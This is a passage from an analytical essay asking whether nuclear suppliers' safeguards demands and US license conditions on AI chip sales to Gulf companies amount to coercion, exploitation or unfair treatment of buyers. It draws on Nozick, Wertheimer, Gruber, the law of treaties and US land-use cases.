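The buyers were divided too. Zambia, a non-aligned country, urged every state to adopt the Protocol. Costa Rica asked suppliers to make the highest safeguards standards a condition of export. The UAE endorsed the Arab Group's statement, which called the Protocol voluntary, but also gave the Protocol its full support. The UAE's delegate said that the right to peaceful nuclear energy is "inextricably linked" to compliance with safeguards, according to a second automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). The UAE already has a Protocol, so it loses nothing if its neighbors need one too.

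The non-aligned states dispute how much a supplier may ask of NPT members, but they do not object to conditions of supply as such. In the Indonesian statement, they insist that suppliers sell nothing to states outside the treaty unless those states meet strict conditions, including full-scope safeguards.

The conference closed on 22 May without settling the dispute. It was the third in a row to fail to agree on a document, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final collapse to divisions over Iran. In June, the European Union said in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that it had wanted clear language on export controls "without mentioning undue restraints". The two sides were apparently still arguing over those words near the end of the conference.

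### Whether suppliers refuse together

Formally, any decision to withhold supply belongs to individual states, not to a group of suppliers. In a paper reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the Zangger Committee describes its understandings as "arrangements unilaterally entered into by Member States", with no status in international law. In *Safeguards* (2025), the Non-Aligned Movement complains about "unilaterally imposed prescriptions", so part of the grievance is that suppliers act on their own authority.

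The legal form probably matters less than the effect. American competition law treats a refusal to sell more harshly when rivals have agreed to it, because the agreement takes away the customer's alternatives. Wertheimer's test also depends on what alternatives the customer has. The table compares four kinds of buyer.

| Buyer and goods | Promise of access | Scrutiny beyond existing duties | Sellers acting together |
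|---|---|---|---|
| State outside the NPT, reactor | None, unless a contract gives one | Full-scope safeguards | Largely, since 1992 |
| NPT member, reactor | Article IV, in general terms | The Protocol from the United States, apparently nothing from Russia or China | No |
| NPT member, enrichment plant | Article IV, on a broad reading | The Protocol or a regional arrangement | Yes, since 2011 |
| Gulf company, AI chips | None | License conditions | One country controls most of the supply |

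The three premises apply together only to an NPT member that wants an enrichment plant. In that case, the claim under Article IV is most disputed, and the extra scrutiny is rarely the real obstacle because hardly any supplier wants to sell such a plant on any terms. For ordinary reactors, a member that dislikes the American conditions can usually buy from Russia instead.

India's dispute over Tarapur is a stronger case of coercion than any of these, although India never joined the NPT and has no claim under Article IV. Congress added a condition to fuel that the United States had promised and had been delivering regularly, so refusing the condition left India below both of Nozick's baselines. American opponents of the sale thought India had forfeited that promise by its 1974 nuclear test. India also held out until France supplied the fuel, so this was at most an attempt at coercion.

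### Chips and the lost status quo

No treaty comparable to the NPT guarantees access to AI chips. World trade rules generally forbid export restrictions, and China complained to the World Trade Organization about the American chip controls in December 2022. But the rules exempt measures that protect essential security interests, which the United States maintains each country judges for itself. A Gulf buyer would therefore struggle to show it had a right to the chips.

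A Gulf buyer could instead argue from past practice that the conditions are coercive, since Gulf companies bought these chips without a US license until 2023. In a similar example from Nozick, a dealer who normally sells drugs to an addict for $20 says he will now supply them only if the addict beats someone up. Nozick counts this as a threat because the addict can no longer buy on the usual terms. It would be an offer if a stranger proposed it after the police had arrested the usual dealer. The United States resembles the usual dealer because its own rule ended the earlier sales.

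Wertheimer's test gives the opposite result, because a seller's habit does not give its customers a right. His test seems better here, since Nozick's, taken literally, would count a baker's price increase as a threat to every regular customer. Past practice matters more when a seller has encouraged buyers to rely on it, for example by letting them build data centers that work only with its chips. Even then, Gulf buyers lost easy access in 2023 to that year's chips. They never had license-free access to the GB300s that the US government approved in 2025, which did not exist before the controls.

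In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber explains how a buyer can lose without anyone threatening it. He argues that powerful states can sometimes go ahead with a new arrangement on their own, which removes the status quo for everyone else. Suppose a smaller state values the existing situation at 10, and larger states create an arrangement worth 6 to it if it joins and 3 if it stays out. It joins voluntarily, but it is 4 worse off than before and cannot return to the original situation. One of Gruber's cases is Mexico, which entered the North American Free Trade Agreement after the United States and Canada had already made a trade deal without it.

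The 2023 license requirement worked in much the same way. Washington wanted to keep chips from China, so it would have had reason to impose the requirement even if no Gulf company ever agreed to its terms. Once it was in place, G42 and Humain could accept conditions or go without most of the chips. Their acceptance shows that they preferred restricted chips to very few chips, but not that they were better off than in 2022. The same caution applies whenever a bargaining model attributes a buyer's acceptance to poor alternatives.

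It is less certain that G42 lost, because it may have gained from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Even a clear loss would not show that the United States had wronged the company. A state that stops selling something dangerous also removes the old status quo, and Gruber's argument does not settle whether that state's former customers had a right to keep buying.

### What treaty law counts as coercion

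The law of treaties defines coercion much more narrowly than either philosopher does. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter, and refusing to sell a reactor is not force.

While governments were negotiating the convention, nineteen states, including India, proposed that force should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that almost any weaker party to a treaty could then try to escape it. The nineteen settled for a separate declaration condemning the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty. The declaration does not make such a treaty void. It also has no test for when withholding trade amounts to coercion, so it does not settle the question of the baseline.

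The International Court of Justice came closer to a test in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's case against the United States. It held that a state may end trade with another whenever it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to continue. The court then found that the American trade embargo had broken a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. By this reasoning, India had an arguable claim over Tarapur because it had a specific promise of fuel. An NPT member relying on Article IV has a weaker claim, and a Gulf chip buyer has hardly any.

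Article 52 would be more relevant to an inspection agreement that Iran signed to avoid further air strikes. Iran told the review conference that the American and Israeli attacks of 2025 and 2026 were unlawful. If they were, an agreement obtained by threatening more of them could be void. A buyer, though, usually wants the same fuel on easier terms, and voiding its agreement would end the fuel supply along with the inspections.

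### Exploitation and unequal treatment

A supplier can treat a buyer unfairly without coercing it. In *Exploitation* (1996), Wertheimer argues that one party can take unfair advantage of another even when both gain and consent. A boat owner who charges a drowning swimmer a fortune for a rescue leaves the swimmer better off but still exploits him. Wertheimer judges how unfair the terms are by comparing them with those that people would reach in a competitive market.

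The terms that free competition would produce are a poor standard for judging whether inspection is exploitative. Reactor suppliers that compete freely tend to give up inspection to win the sale, and the people endangered by a bomb made from diverted material have no say in the deal. Light inspection therefore doesn't show that a deal is fair. Inspection also costs the supplier money and brings it little profit, unless the supplier's officials use their visits to learn commercial secrets, as some Brazilians feared. Exploitation is a more plausible charge against commercial terms that a seller adds because the buyer has no other supplier.

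Complaints about unequal treatment depend on what other buyers get. Saudi Arabia received easier terms than the UAE, but that did not make the UAE's terms coercive. A buyer's past conduct or its wish to enrich uranium can justify different terms. Other differences are harder to defend. The Arab Group objected at the conference both to extra conditions on NPT members and to any further exemption from the suppliers' rules for a state outside the treaty. India received such an exemption in 2008, and Arab governments presumably had Israel in mind as the next candidate.

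A supplier can make unequal terms equal by tightening the easier ones or relaxing the stricter ones. The non-aligned states asked the nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards themselves, which would make the system more equal without reducing inspections. This would not help a buyer whose complaint was coercion rather than inequality.

### Demands unrelated to the risk

A demand is related to the risk if meeting it would make misuse less likely or easier to detect. The Additional Protocol easily passes this test, and so does a ban on enrichment, even if the buyer resents it. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers mostly passes, because their equipment could have been used to steal technology, although it also helped American companies sell more. The demands for investment in American data centers and for Saudi Arabia to join the Abraham Accords both fail, since neither affects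 what happens to a chip or a reactor.

Saudi Arabia's promise to prefer American suppliers is a mixed case. Work done with American companies takes place on sites that the new safeguards cover, so more American business would mean more inspection, but also more reactor sales for Westinghouse.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar problem in land use. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a couple wanted to replace their beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission worried that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road, and it would grant a permit only if the couple let the public walk across their beach. The court ruled against the commission because a path for people already on the beach would not help people on the road see the ocean. It said that imposing a condition unrelated to the reason for refusing a permit was like extortion. In *Dolan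 v. City of Tigard* (1994), the court added that a condition must also be roughly proportionate to the harm the development would cause.

These cases do not bind export officials, but their reasoning applies to export licenses too. The Commerce Department might withhold chips because China could get them, but Emirati money for a data center in Texas does not reduce that danger. If the chips are safe enough to export without the investment, security is no reason to keep withholding the license.

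Defenders of such deals can reply that governments often combine unrelated matters in negotiations, and that investment is just one of the terms. American law also allows export controls for foreign policy reasons, which include much more than preventing misuse. This reply works for a seller that openly bargains over something it is free to keep, but less well for one that has justified its control over the sale by pointing to a danger. Unrelated demands also make the related ones less believable, because a buyer that has seen a security review turn into a negotiation over investment has reason to question the purpose of the next inspection.

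### Why suppliers inspect only the buyer

Bhabha complained in 1956 that inspection would fall only on states that needed help. The best answer is that the buyer receives the goods and the danger lies in how it uses them. A reactor's buyer could use it to make plutonium, while the supplier receives only money. Similarly, a bank that lends against a building may inspect it, and the borrower does not expect to inspect the bank. One-way inspection need not imply that the buyer is less trustworthy or of lower rank.

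This defense justifies item-specific safeguards, but full-scope safeguards need a further argument. One is that imported fuel frees a country's own uranium for weapons, so the sale can contribute to a bomb even if none of the imported fuel is diverted. Another is that engineers can use their experience with an imported reactor to build a secret one. Both arguments are reasonable, but they become weaker the less an inspected site has to do with what the supplier sold.

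The defense also leaves out the supplier's own plants. American companies train powerful AI models on the same kinds of chips that G42 had to monitor, and misuse of those models could harm people in the Gulf. The defense does not justify the nuclear-weapon states' exemption from compulsory inspection either. A buyer can fairly object to this, but the objection is to the rules for powerful states in general and would stand even without the sale.

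The supplier also creates risks for the buyer. It can stop deliveries, as the United States did to India, or change the terms once the buyer depends on it. Inspecting the supplier would do little to reduce these risks. A buyer gets more protection from a stock of fuel, from consent given years in advance, as Japan and Euratom obtained, or from a clause limiting the reasons for a cutoff. A supplier that expects permanent inspection but refuses to commit to any of these is asking the buyer to bear most of the risk in the sale.

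Finally, the defense supports inspection only while the goods are dangerous. Reactor plutonium will still be usable in a weapon thousands of years from now, so the defense supports safeguards on it indefinitely. A rack of GB300s will probably be obsolete within a decade, and the defense would then no longer support inspecting it.
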